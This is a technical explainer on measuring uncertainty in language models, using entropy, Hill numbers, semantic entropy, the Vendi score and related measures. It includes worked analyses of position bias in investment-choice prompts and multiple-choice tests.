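Researchers call uncertainty about the die aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, and uncertainty about the quiz question epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) states that no extra context or training data would improve on a 50% forecast for a fair coin. But training data that contained the quiz answer would remove the model's uncertainty about it.

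Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the distinction exact. Write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's. The average surprisal of true answers under the model splits into two parts:

−Σ p* ln p = H(p*) + Σ p* ln(p*/p)

The first part, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra surprisal from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it measures the epistemic uncertainty. The two parts are 1.79 and 0 nats for the die, and 0 and 1.79 nats for the quiz question.

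They then prove that nobody can recover the second part from p alone. With K possible answers, p gives the least likely one a probability of at most 1/K. If the true distribution puts all its probability on that answer, the KL divergence is at least ln K. If the true distribution is p itself, the divergence is 0. Since p is the same in both cases, any formula that uses only p, including the entropy and the Hill numbers of every order, gives the same value for both.

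Low entropy is just as ambiguous. The distribution with 92.5% on "4" has a D1 of 1.47, which would indicate confidence on a factual question. But the KL divergence between a fair die and this distribution is 1.72 nats, almost as large as for the quiz question.

Entropy is much more useful when every question has one right answer. The KL divergence is then the surprisal of the right answer, which is high when the distribution is spread out because no answer can have a high probability. Tomov and colleagues tested this with six models and a version of entropy that groups answers by meaning. They measured how often this entropy correctly ranked two questions by the model's true error, where guessing would score 0.50. Scores were 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia with single answers. On questions with several right answers, such as one that asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, they fell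 to 0.52 to 0.59 in one dataset and 0.57 to 0.67 in another.

The researchers estimated the "true" distributions for ambiguous questions by counting how often each answer occurs with the subject in Wikipedia. These scores depend on those counts, but the proof does not. Nobody has shown that a perfect model would answer in the same proportions, and a user who asks for one component may not want it to.

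### Attempts to separate the two

A single distribution is not enough, so most methods add information from another source. The standard approach uses several models. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average distribution, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty. If six models all spread their probability evenly over a die's faces, epistemic uncertainty is 0. If each gives probability 1 to a different quiz answer, aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and epistemic uncertainty is ln 6.

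The method cannot detect ignorance that all the models share. If six models all spread their probability evenly over the quiz answers, it gives the same result as for six models of a fair die. It can also overestimate ignorance. Tomov and colleagues point out that if each of six models puts all its probability on a different face of the die, their average matches the true odds exactly, but the measured ignorance is at its maximum. In their tests, a three-model version scored at least 0.85 on single-answer trivia and no better than 0.51 on the first ambiguous dataset.

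Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the error such groups can detect. The detectable part is the improvement in prediction from pooling the models, and the undetectable part is the error that remains after pooling. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the undetectable part shrinks faster in all six series of models they fitted. In their fits for pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the detectable part by about 24% and the undetectable part by about 47%. Disagreement would therefore reveal a larger share of the error in larger models. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of text's inherent unpredictability, which nobody can observe directly.

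A more basic objection is to defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the entropy-based measure. If someone rolls a die and covers it with a cup, records of other rolls will never reveal the face, but looking under the cup will. The measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic, but the definition does not if "more data" means more of the same data. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of data someone can collect. He also proves that disagreement between models can vanish while ignorance remains, or can merely reflect the random starting values of training.

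Another approach uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) labelled a small model's uncertainty about a token as epistemic if the large model was confident there, and as roughly aleatoric otherwise. A simple classifier using the small model's internal activations could predict the label, with a ranking score above 0.9 on Wikipedia text. Leaving out the intermediate cases made the task easier than it would be in practice. Internal classifiers did much worse in tests by Tomov and colleagues, scoring 0.56 to 0.65 on the first ambiguous dataset, where the target was the error against estimated true distributions.

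This stand-in can fail on a die roll. If a small model gave each face equal probability and the large model put 92% on "4", the method would classify the small model's correct distribution as ignorance.

Ahdritz and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no second model. They showed the small model the prompt followed by a possible answer, then repeated the prompt. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy the answer it just saw, so its entropy should fall. A fair die, by contrast, should still have six effective options after a roll of 4. The test predicted the large model's confidence better than chance, but it depends on the model treating earlier rolls as irrelevant.

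*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) looks for aleatoric uncertainty in the possible readings of the question instead of in the answers. That would suit a vague question, but a request to roll a die has only one reading, so all the uncertainty is in the outcome.

### When only the top 20 probabilities are available

Entropy requires the whole distribution, which anyone can compute for a model with downloadable weights. Commercial interfaces return less of it. Toney-Wails and Wails reported in 2025 that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's gave only the 20 most likely tokens. Providers can change what they return or restrict it to certain models, so a researcher should check the exact model's documentation before planning a study.

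The entropy missed by leaving out the unlisted tokens depends on how much probability they have. If n unlisted tokens share a total probability m, they contribute at most −m ln(m/n) to the entropy, which happens when they are equally likely. For m = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 150,000, this maximum is about 0.165 nats, which would raise D1 by 18%. Counting them as a single "other" token recovers 0.046 nats and leaves up to 0.119 unaccounted for. The list also gives a minimum, because no unlisted token can be more probable than the last one listed. If that one has a probability of 0.001, the missing contribution is at least 0.01 × 6.9, or 0.069 nats.

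D2 is much less sensitive than D1 to how the unreported probability is distributed, because it squares each probability. Suppose an interface returned probabilities only for the six faces of a die, at 16.5% each. Depending on how the remaining 1% is distributed, D1 could be anywhere from 6.23 to 7.02, while D2 would be 6.12 in every case.

The problem is far worse for flat distributions. A list of 20 tokens plus "other" can never give more than 21 effective options, but seven of the ten prompts that Toney-Wails and Wails used have more outcomes than that. One prompt was for a bingo ball, which has 75 possible numbers. If each number is one token, a perfectly uniform model would have 20/75 of its probability on the list and the rest on "other", which gives a D1 of about 4 instead of 75. The researchers describe their entropies as slight underestimates, but the shortfall here would be large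 for a well-calibrated model. DeepSeek was still far from uniform, because it gave its chosen number an average probability of 0.87 when the prompt had no cue. The probability of the leading token is better evidence than the truncated entropy when there are many possible outcomes.

### Estimating entropy from samples

If an interface returns no probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and compute the entropy of the observed frequencies. This estimate is too low on average, because a small sample misses some options and makes others look more common than they are. Five rolls of a fair die give an average entropy of 1.19 nats, equivalent to 3.3 faces, instead of the true 1.79 nats, equivalent to 6. With K options and a large number of samples N, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. For a hundred rolls, the shortfall is about 0.025 nats, which gives an estimate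 equivalent to 5.85 faces. The share of matching pairs, from which D2 is calculated, does not have this bias.

Sampling error can also make a good forecast look bad. In two of their simulations, Dai and colleagues estimated the calibration error of the exact probabilities within subgroups of cases. The true error was zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried. This is because the estimate is the largest absolute gap across many groups, and chance always produces some gap.

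Small samples are least informative about rare outcomes. If a model asked to flip a coin answers heads ten times out of ten, we can rule out a fair coin, but at 95% confidence we can conclude only that its probability of heads is above about 74%. Toney-Wails and Wails recorded the token probabilities, which put it above 99%.

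## A fifty-fifty choice produced by the order of the options

A model that always picks the first of two options will pick each option in half of the prompts if the researcher puts each one first half the time. This even split makes the model look undecided, even though the order determines every choice. A study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues contains an unusually clear example.

### The investment prompts

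The study's household investment question offers a choice between 20,000 dollars in 6 months and a larger sum in 10 years. The researchers wrote 960 versions of it. They varied the larger sum (100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars), the labels ("a" and "b", or "x" and "y") and the order of the two options. They also used eight framings, such as a decision by a committee. Most versions set a deadline, from 1 month to 50 years, and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit by then. The researchers gave each of 30 models all 960 prompts and recorded one answer to each prompt.

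When the deadline is 1, 2 or 5 years, only the 6-month option pays out in time, so it is the right choice. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it every time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that is the study's main subject, chose the 10-year option 47% of the time when the deadline was 1 year, 50% at 2 years and 53% at 5 years.

Those figures look like coin flips. However, the 96 prompts at each deadline form 48 pairs that differ only in the order of the options, and the model gave the same answer in both orders in only 6%, 0% and 6% of the pairs. The published percentages are enough to work out the number of pairs of each kind:

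| Deadline | Long-term share of answers | Short-term in both orders | Answer changed with the order | Long-term in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34% | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 months | 8% | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 months | 0% | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 47% | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 years | 50% | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 years | 53% | 0 | 45 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100% | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| None | 96% | 0 | 4 | 44 |

A pair whose answer changes with the order adds one long-term and one short-term answer to the total. When nearly every pair changes, the share of long-term answers has to be close to 50%, so the 50% provides almost no information about the two investments. Random answers don't explain the result either, because if each answer were an independent toss of a fair coin, only about 24 of the 48 pairs would change.

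At these three deadlines, the model's choices best matched a rule of taking the first option. Different labels made almost no difference, so the model was not simply favouring the token "a". Rios-Sialer and colleagues add that different framings pushed the model towards opposite choices, but the counts show that this effect was very small at most. At 2 years, reversing the order changed the choice in every pair, so the long-term share must be exactly 50% under every framing.

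Order can also distort the results of much larger models. With no deadline in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. The overall figure of 62% could be mistaken for a mild preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar gap (94% and 17%), while Claude Opus 4.7 had almost none (96% and 92%). Haiku and Sonnet favoured the second option, whereas Qwen had favoured the first. Qwen's answers hardly depended on the order when there was no deadline, so a model can pass an order test on one version of a question and fail it on another.

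Haiku had some preference for the larger sum, but in most pairs the order of the options outweighed it. The percentages imply that Haiku chose the long-term option in both orders in 11 of the 48 pairs, and the short-term option in both orders in none. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect of order when they call Haiku's 62% entirely a positional artifact.

### Diversity within prompts and between them

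Ecologists divide pooled diversity by the average diversity within each plot. The same method works here if we treat each order of the options as a plot and the two investments as the species.

Suppose the two orders are equally common. The logarithm of the between-prompt factor is the mutual information between the order and the answer, one of the quantities that Leinster uses to describe communities made up of smaller communities:

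mutual information = pooled entropy − average entropy within a prompt

This is how much learning the order of the options reduces uncertainty about the answer on average, in nats. With two orders it is at most ln 2, which it reaches when the order fully determines the answer, so the between-prompt factor is at most 2.

Suppose the model gives the first option a probability of 0.98 in both orders. The long-term option has a probability of 0.98 in one prompt and 0.02 in the other. Each prompt has an entropy of 0.098 nats, or 1.10 effective options. The pooled distribution is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, or 2 effective options. The difference of 0.595 nats is the mutual information, and its exponential, 1.81, is the between-prompt factor. Most of the pooled diversity therefore comes from the researcher's decision to use both orders.

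Other probabilities give the same pooled number:

| Probability of the first option, in both orders | Options within a prompt | Between-prompt factor | Pooled options | Pairs that change if the model samples at T = 1 | Pairs that change if it takes the likelier label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 100% |

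The pooled number depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. If 90% of users put the short-term option first, the model in the top row would choose that option 88% of the time overall, and the pooled number would fall to 1.43 even though the model had not changed.

### Is the model uncertain?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that at deadlines of 1 to 5 years Qwen is "not uncertain" but "positionally polarized", and they describe its 50% as the average of two nearly deterministic behaviours, as in the top row of the table. Whether their results support this conclusion depends on how they turned the model's probabilities into answers.

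One method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so an answer shows only which label was more probable. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the model would be almost evenly split on every prompt, but it would give the same answers as with 0.98 and 0.02, as the last column shows.

If they sampled the answers instead, the results are much more informative. Let p be the probability that the model picks the first option, and suppose it is the same in every prompt. A pair changes if the model picks the first option in both orders or the second option in both, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². All 48 pairs changed at the 2-year deadline, so p would be above about 0.97, at 95% confidence. Across the three deadlines, 138 of 144 pairs changed, which best fits a p of about 0.98. These values of p apply only at the temperature the researchers used. If that was 0.5, a p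 of 0.97 would correspond to about 0.85 at a temperature of 1.

The researchers don't state how they decoded the answers to the investment prompts. They used greedy decoding for a separate questionnaire on delayed rewards, and caution that sampled answers to it might differ. Greedy decoding seems more likely for the investment prompts too, and if they used it, the answers alone cannot establish that the model was certain.

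They still make a split as close as 0.51 to 0.49, a logit gap of 0.04, hard to believe. At the 2-year deadline, the first option would have to keep this tiny lead in all 96 prompts, across three sums of money, two sets of labels and eight framings. Such changes would normally move a logit gap by more than 0.04. The effect of position is therefore probably larger than the combined effect of everything else that varied, but the first option's probability could as easily be 0.75 as 0.98.

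Measuring the probability of each label at the decision token, in both orders, would settle the question. Qwen's weights are public, so this takes one pass through the network per prompt. If the within-prompt number is close to 1, Rios-Sialer and colleagues are right, and if it is close to 2, the model was near a tie. They already measured entropy at this token for their patching experiment and found about 0.05 nats on a prompt without a deadline, but the order hardly affects the model's choice on such prompts.

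If a model's provider returns no probabilities, a researcher could send each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. All ten answers would agree about 82% of the time if the model gave one of the two options a probability of 0.98, but about 0.2% of the time if it gave that option a probability of 0.51.

### Preference and position in the logits

The label probabilities would also show whether the order of the options hides a preference for one investment. For each order, we can compute the logit gap in favour of the long-term option. The average of the two gaps measures the preference that doesn't depend on position, and half the difference between them measures the effect of position.

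Suppose the long-term option has a probability of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The gaps are 3.89 and −0.85, so the preference is 1.52 and the position effect is 2.37. Without the position effect, the long-term option would have a probability of 0.82. The greedy answer would still change with the order, because the position effect is larger than the preference. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has no preference.

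The counts for Qwen suggest that its preference may have moved gradually from the short-term to the long-term option as the deadline lengthened, with the position effect dominating in the middle. Qwen chose the short-term option in both orders for all 48 pairs at 6 months and for three pairs at 1 year. At 2 years, it never chose the same option in both orders. It chose the long-term option in both orders for three pairs at 5 years and for all 48 at 10 years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret the results as three separate modes of behaviour. Greedy answers record only the sign of each gap, so they would look like separate modes under either account, and the six consistent pairs at 1 and 5 years are too few to choose between the two.

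None of this would make the model's choice a sound one. Even if the first option has a probability of 0.98, the low entropy describes only the next token for one prompt. A user who asked the same question ten times would get nearly identical answers and might mistake the consistency for a considered view, even though swapping two lines of the prompt would have reversed the answer. Describing the model as "not uncertain" could therefore be correct about the token and still mislead the user about the investment.

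### Order bias in multiple-choice tests

Order effects matter most in practice for multiple-choice tests, which researchers use to compare models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured them on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They ran the test four times, with every right answer at (A), then at (B), and so on, and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst scores. A model that always answered (A) would score 100% in one run and 0% in the other three. Its average would be 25%, the same as random guessing, much as Qwen's choices averaged 50%.

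| Model | Gap when answering directly (points) | Gap with step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The largest model was less biased than the smallest, but Qwen3-235B had a bigger gap than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. Asking models to think step by step reduced the bias more consistently than using a larger model, although it didn't help GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also describe "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune. They tested two of these on multiple-choice questions, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4, already had little bias without the long reasoning.

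The rest of the prompt can make the bias worse. With five worked examples before each question, the gap rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the right answers in the examples were not evenly spread over the labels. The gap also varied with language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, though the Chinese test used far fewer questions.

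These gaps understate how often answers change. If moving the right answer from (A) to (B) turns a hundred right answers wrong and a hundred wrong answers right, the score stays the same. Li and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0, which is greedy decoding, so their scores, like the greedy answers to the investment prompts, don't show how much the probabilities shifted. A 10-point gap could come from large shifts or from small ones on questions where two options were nearly tied.

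Their design also can't separate the effects of an option's position and its letter, because the first option is always (A). *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) separates the two in a related task, in which models write multiple-choice questions and choose where to put the right answer. With letters, Llama models favoured "A" and Qwen3 models "B", and nearly all models underused "D". When the researchers removed the letters, the right answers shifted towards the first position. The letters had therefore suppressed a preference for the first position, at least when models write the questions.

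Some of the bias may come from training. Developers often train a model on scores from a reward model, a second network that rates its replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even strong reward models have position bias, and warns that a model trained on their scores could learn the same bias.

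## Answers that share a meaning or a first token

The investment prompts labeled each option, so each label token stood for exactly one answer. Without labels, the same answer can often begin with different tokens, and several answers can begin with the same token. Next-token entropy overstates the model's uncertainty about the answer in the first case and understates it in the second.

### Several tokens for one answer

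Suppose someone asks a model whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. The next-token distribution is 45% "Yes", 25% "yes", 20% "Sure" and 10% "No". Its entropy is 1.258 nats, or 3.5 effective tokens. But the first three tokens give the same answer, which has a total probability of 90%. The entropy over the two answers is 0.325 nats, or 1.4 effective answers.

The chain rule separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

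1.258 = 0.325 + 0.9 × 1.037

The last term is 74% of the total, and it concerns only how the model will phrase a yes.

### Several answers behind one token

Suppose a model has to name one of five people (Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles or Cathryn) and all five are equally likely. If each name is a single token, the effective number of options is 5. But if the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits each name after its first letter, the first token is "A" with a probability of 20%, "B" with 40% or "C" with 40%, and the effective number of options is 2.87.

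The missing uncertainty is in the second token. After "B" or "C", two equally likely names remain, so the total entropy is 1.055 + 0.8 × 0.693 = 1.609 nats, which is ln 5. The entropy over names is the same under either tokenizer, so first-token entropies from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

The split can also change how likely each answer is. At a temperature of 0.5, names that are single tokens would each keep their 20% probability. With split names, the first letters would have probabilities of 11%, 44% and 44%, so Alice would be half as likely as each of the other names.

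If every answer begins with "The", the first token has almost no entropy, even though the answer is still uncertain. A researcher can look for a later token that distinguishes the answers, but its position may vary between replies. Alternatively, they can sample complete answers and compare their meanings.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of whole answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the standard procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, then grouped them by mutual entailment, which means that two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 judged this by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matched none started a new group.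 The researchers then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescaled the totals to sum to 1 and computed their entropy. A simpler version that uses each group's share of the sample instead of the probabilities worked about as well.

One of their examples is a question about what the drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is the G12C form of a protein called KRAS. Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but seven name G12C and three name G12D. There are then 10 effective texts but only 1.84 effective meanings.

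The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that can change from one random draw to the next. They tested six open models on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biomedicine and school arithmetic. They scored each measure by the chance that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On average, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over the exact wording scored 0.691.

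The grouping sometimes wrongly separated answers that didn't conflict. For example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a likely confabulation.

A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using seven sets of questions and models up to GPT-5.4. Among questions that drew false or unsupported answers, 39% to 99%, depending on the set, had samples that all fell into one meaning group. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had ranking scores of only 0.48 to 0.62. A score based on token probabilities did better on all seven sets (0.56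 to 0.81), though it also missed many confident errors.

Part of the problem may be how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used the similarity of embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, instead of mutual entailment. Two summaries that differ in only one number could easily have similar embeddings and end up in the same group.

Sampling may be unnecessary for short factual answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) generated one greedy answer per question and computed the entropy at its first meaningful token, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They compared this entropy with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the greedy one. Across three small models and two sets of trivia questions, the average ranking score was 0.820 for first-token entropy and 0.793 for agreement between samples. First-token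 entropy was significantly better in only three of the six comparisons, but it needed about one eleventh of the computation. The result is plausible for trivia because different names usually begin with different tokens. Gabriel and Wang did not test long answers, and they warn that their measure won't reliably catch confident errors.

High semantic entropy is ambiguous too, because a question may have several right answers, as in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of whole answers, which makes the entropy less reliable.

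### Estimating the number of meanings

Ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce. To reduce this problem, Park and Cho steer each new sample away from the meanings of earlier ones, then reweight the samples to correct for the steering (*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*). Ecological surveys can similarly miss rare species, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) apply ecologists' methods for this problem to language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

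The basic method, the Good–Turing estimate, relies on singletons, the species that appear exactly once in a sample. If f of the n individuals are singletons, the estimated coverage is

coverage = 1 − f/n

Dividing the number of observed species, here meanings, by the coverage gives an estimate of the total. Suppose ten answers have four meanings, which appear 5, 3, 1 and 1 times. Two meanings appear only once, so the coverage is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.8, or 5.

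This estimate is probably too low. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) explains that Good's result concerns the probability that the next draw is a new species, not the share of species still unseen. Unseen species tend to be rare, so a 20% chance of a new meaning could be split among several meanings. The estimate also fails if all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then 0. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, based on the similarities between answers. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two.

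They also use coverage to correct the entropy. They scale down the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings, then give extra weight to rare meanings because a small sample could easily have missed them. In the example, this raises the effective number of meanings from 3.2 to 4.3.

McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five open models and four sets of questions. In all 20 combinations, it brought the ten-sample estimate closer to a reference value from 100 samples. That reference is an estimate too and may also be too low. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples, which outranked existing methods on 58 real sets of species counts.

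Three methods were statistically in contention for first place at identifying wrong answers, and two of them simply estimated the number of meanings. That number corresponds to the Hill number of order 0, which is useless for a next-token distribution, but the estimate works here because it reflects only the meanings common enough to affect a small sample.

### Hill numbers with partial similarity

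Mutual entailment gives only two verdicts, same or different. Leinster describes a version of the Hill numbers, developed with Christina Cobbold, in which options can be partly similar. Let Z(i, j) be the similarity between options i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The ordinariness of option i is its average similarity to an option drawn at random:

o(i) = Σ Z(i, j) p(j)

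An option can be rare but still ordinary, if it resembles common ones. The ordinary Hill numbers average the rarities 1/p(i), and the new ones average 1/o(i) in the same way:

Dq = (Σ p(i) o(i)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At order 1 this becomes exp(−Σ p(i) ln o(i)). If different options have no similarity, o(i) equals p(i) and the result is the ordinary Hill number. Miller (2026) proves in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* that if the similarities divide the options into groups, the logarithm of the order-1 number is the Shannon entropy of the groups. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is therefore a special case.

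In the rice example, suppose "Yes" and "yes" are identical, "Sure" has a similarity of 0.8 to both because it is less firm, and "No" has no similarity to any of them. The ordinariness of "Sure" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.76. It is 0.86 for "Yes" and "yes", and 0.10 for "No". The third row of the table shows the result, and the other rows use the same probabilities with different similarities:

| Similarities | D1 | D2 |
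|---|---|---|
| All four tokens are completely different | 3.52 | 3.17 |
| "Yes", "yes" and "Sure" are identical | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| "Sure" has a similarity of 0.8 to "Yes" and "yes" | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| The same, but "No" has a similarity of 0.5 to the other three | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| A program accepts only "Yes" and treats everything else as a no | 1.99 | 1.98 |

The fourth row shows how automatic similarity scores can understate a language model's uncertainty. An embedding model might rate "Yes" and "No" as fairly similar because both are short replies to the same question. In the last row, the program's rule makes the outcome almost an even split, although the language model strongly favours yes.

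So the similarities have to depend on how the answer will be used. Farquhar and colleagues left the judgement to GPT-3.5, while Pawar and colleagues chose a separate similarity threshold for each set of questions, between 0.80 and 0.95. Neither method takes account of what a particular user will do with the answer. To set the similarity between two options by hand, Leinster suggests deciding how many effective options, d, an equal mixture of them would contain, then using 2/d − 1. He also stresses that ignoring similarity is itself a choice to treat all options as having nothing in common.

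The choice of similarities can reverse a comparison of diversity. Leinster compares butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those nearer the ground. If all species are treated as completely different, the canopy is at least as diverse at essentially every order. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the butterflies nearer the ground are more diverse at most orders, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus.

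With partial or overlapping similarities, learning something about an answer can also increase its similarity-sensitive entropy on average, which never happens with Shannon entropy. Miller points out that three options are enough for this to occur. Suppose a model answers "1998" half the time, and "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" a quarter of the time each. If we treat the year as identical to either date, but the two dates as completely different, the entropy is 0.144 nats. If we then learn whether the answer includes a full date, the entropy becomes 0 when it doesn't and 0.693 nats when it does. The average is 0.347 nats, more than twice the original value.

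### The Vendi score

The Vendi score is another effective number that accounts for similarity. It can be computed from a collection of items, such as sampled answers, without groups or probabilities. Friedman and Dieng introduced the order-1 version in 2022, and Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) extended it to other orders in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*.

To compute it for n items, a researcher divides the n × n table of similarities by n and finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. With a suitable similarity function, these are non-negative and sum to 1, so they behave like probabilities. The Vendi score is their Hill number:

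VSq = (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At order 1, the Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if every two items are either identical or completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the different kinds of item. The Vendi score then equals the ordinary Hill number.

With partial similarity, the Vendi score differs from Leinster and Cobbold's measure. For 20 replies to the rice question in the original proportions, with the similarities from the third row of the table, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06. These give an order-1 Vendi score of 1.73, compared with 1.48 in the table. The two measures shouldn't be mixed in one comparison.

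Pawar and colleagues tested an entropy of this kind, computed from the embedding similarities without a threshold. With GPT-5.4, its ranking score was 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for semantic entropy. This suggests that the threshold discarded useful differences between answers. But the improvement depended on the model, and with GPT-4.1-mini it scored only 0.47 and 0.58.

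### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Grouping "Sure" with "Yes" assumes that the first token reveals the answer, but "Sure" may only be a polite opening. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions by checking whether the label with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply.

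On 414 opinion-survey questions, the most probable first-token label differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Some replies began with a conversational phrase, and others declined to answer. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not eliminate it. Including a sample question with the answer "C" increased the mismatch for most models. The largest Llama 2 model then had "C" as its most probable label about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

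The mismatch can also distort test scores. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that an early Gemma model scored 30.2% on the MMLU test when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer. For a Mistral model of the same size, the two scores were almost equal (53.2% and 53.6%).

Newer models can also write an answer that differs from their most probable one, even when they stick to the requested format. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models for ratings and compared the rating each one wrote with the rating that had the highest probability. The two matched for 95% to 99% of items with Qwen3-8B, but for as few as 58% with OLMo. Nearly all the probability was on valid ratings, so conversational openings were not the cause.

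One possible cause is that models write some numbers in several tokens. Suppose a model writes the first letter of each of the five names as a separate token, and that Alice has a probability of 30%, Bob 25%, and the other three 15% each. One of those three also starts with "B", so "B" is the most probable first token, at 40%. Greedy decoding picks "B" and then completes it as "Bob", although Alice is the most probable name.

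In other settings the first token is a good guide to the model's answer. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely matched repeated sampling in its simulated survey. The mismatch between first tokens and written answers varies so much between models and formats that researchers should check it on a sample before relying on first-token entropy.

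When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the first token may have little effect on the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all its probability to one token, but it solved about as many problems when it started with one of the others. Its low first-token entropy therefore reflected how it usually phrases the start of a solution rather than confidence in an answer.

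### Fixing the opening of the answer

A common remedy is to write the start of the model's reply for it, so that the next token has to be the choice. The colon in "I choose:" serves the same purpose, though the model was asked to write that opening itself. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* by beginning each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reading the probabilities of the next token.

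They wanted to prevent two kinds of error: the most probable token may not be a label at all, or it may match a label but have another meaning, like the first word of "A possible answer could be C". The table shows their results on MMLU. The middle columns give the share of questions on which the most probable token was a valid label, and the last two give accuracy when only the labels' probabilities count.

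| Model | Valid label, no opening | Valid label, fixed opening | Accuracy, no opening | Accuracy, fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

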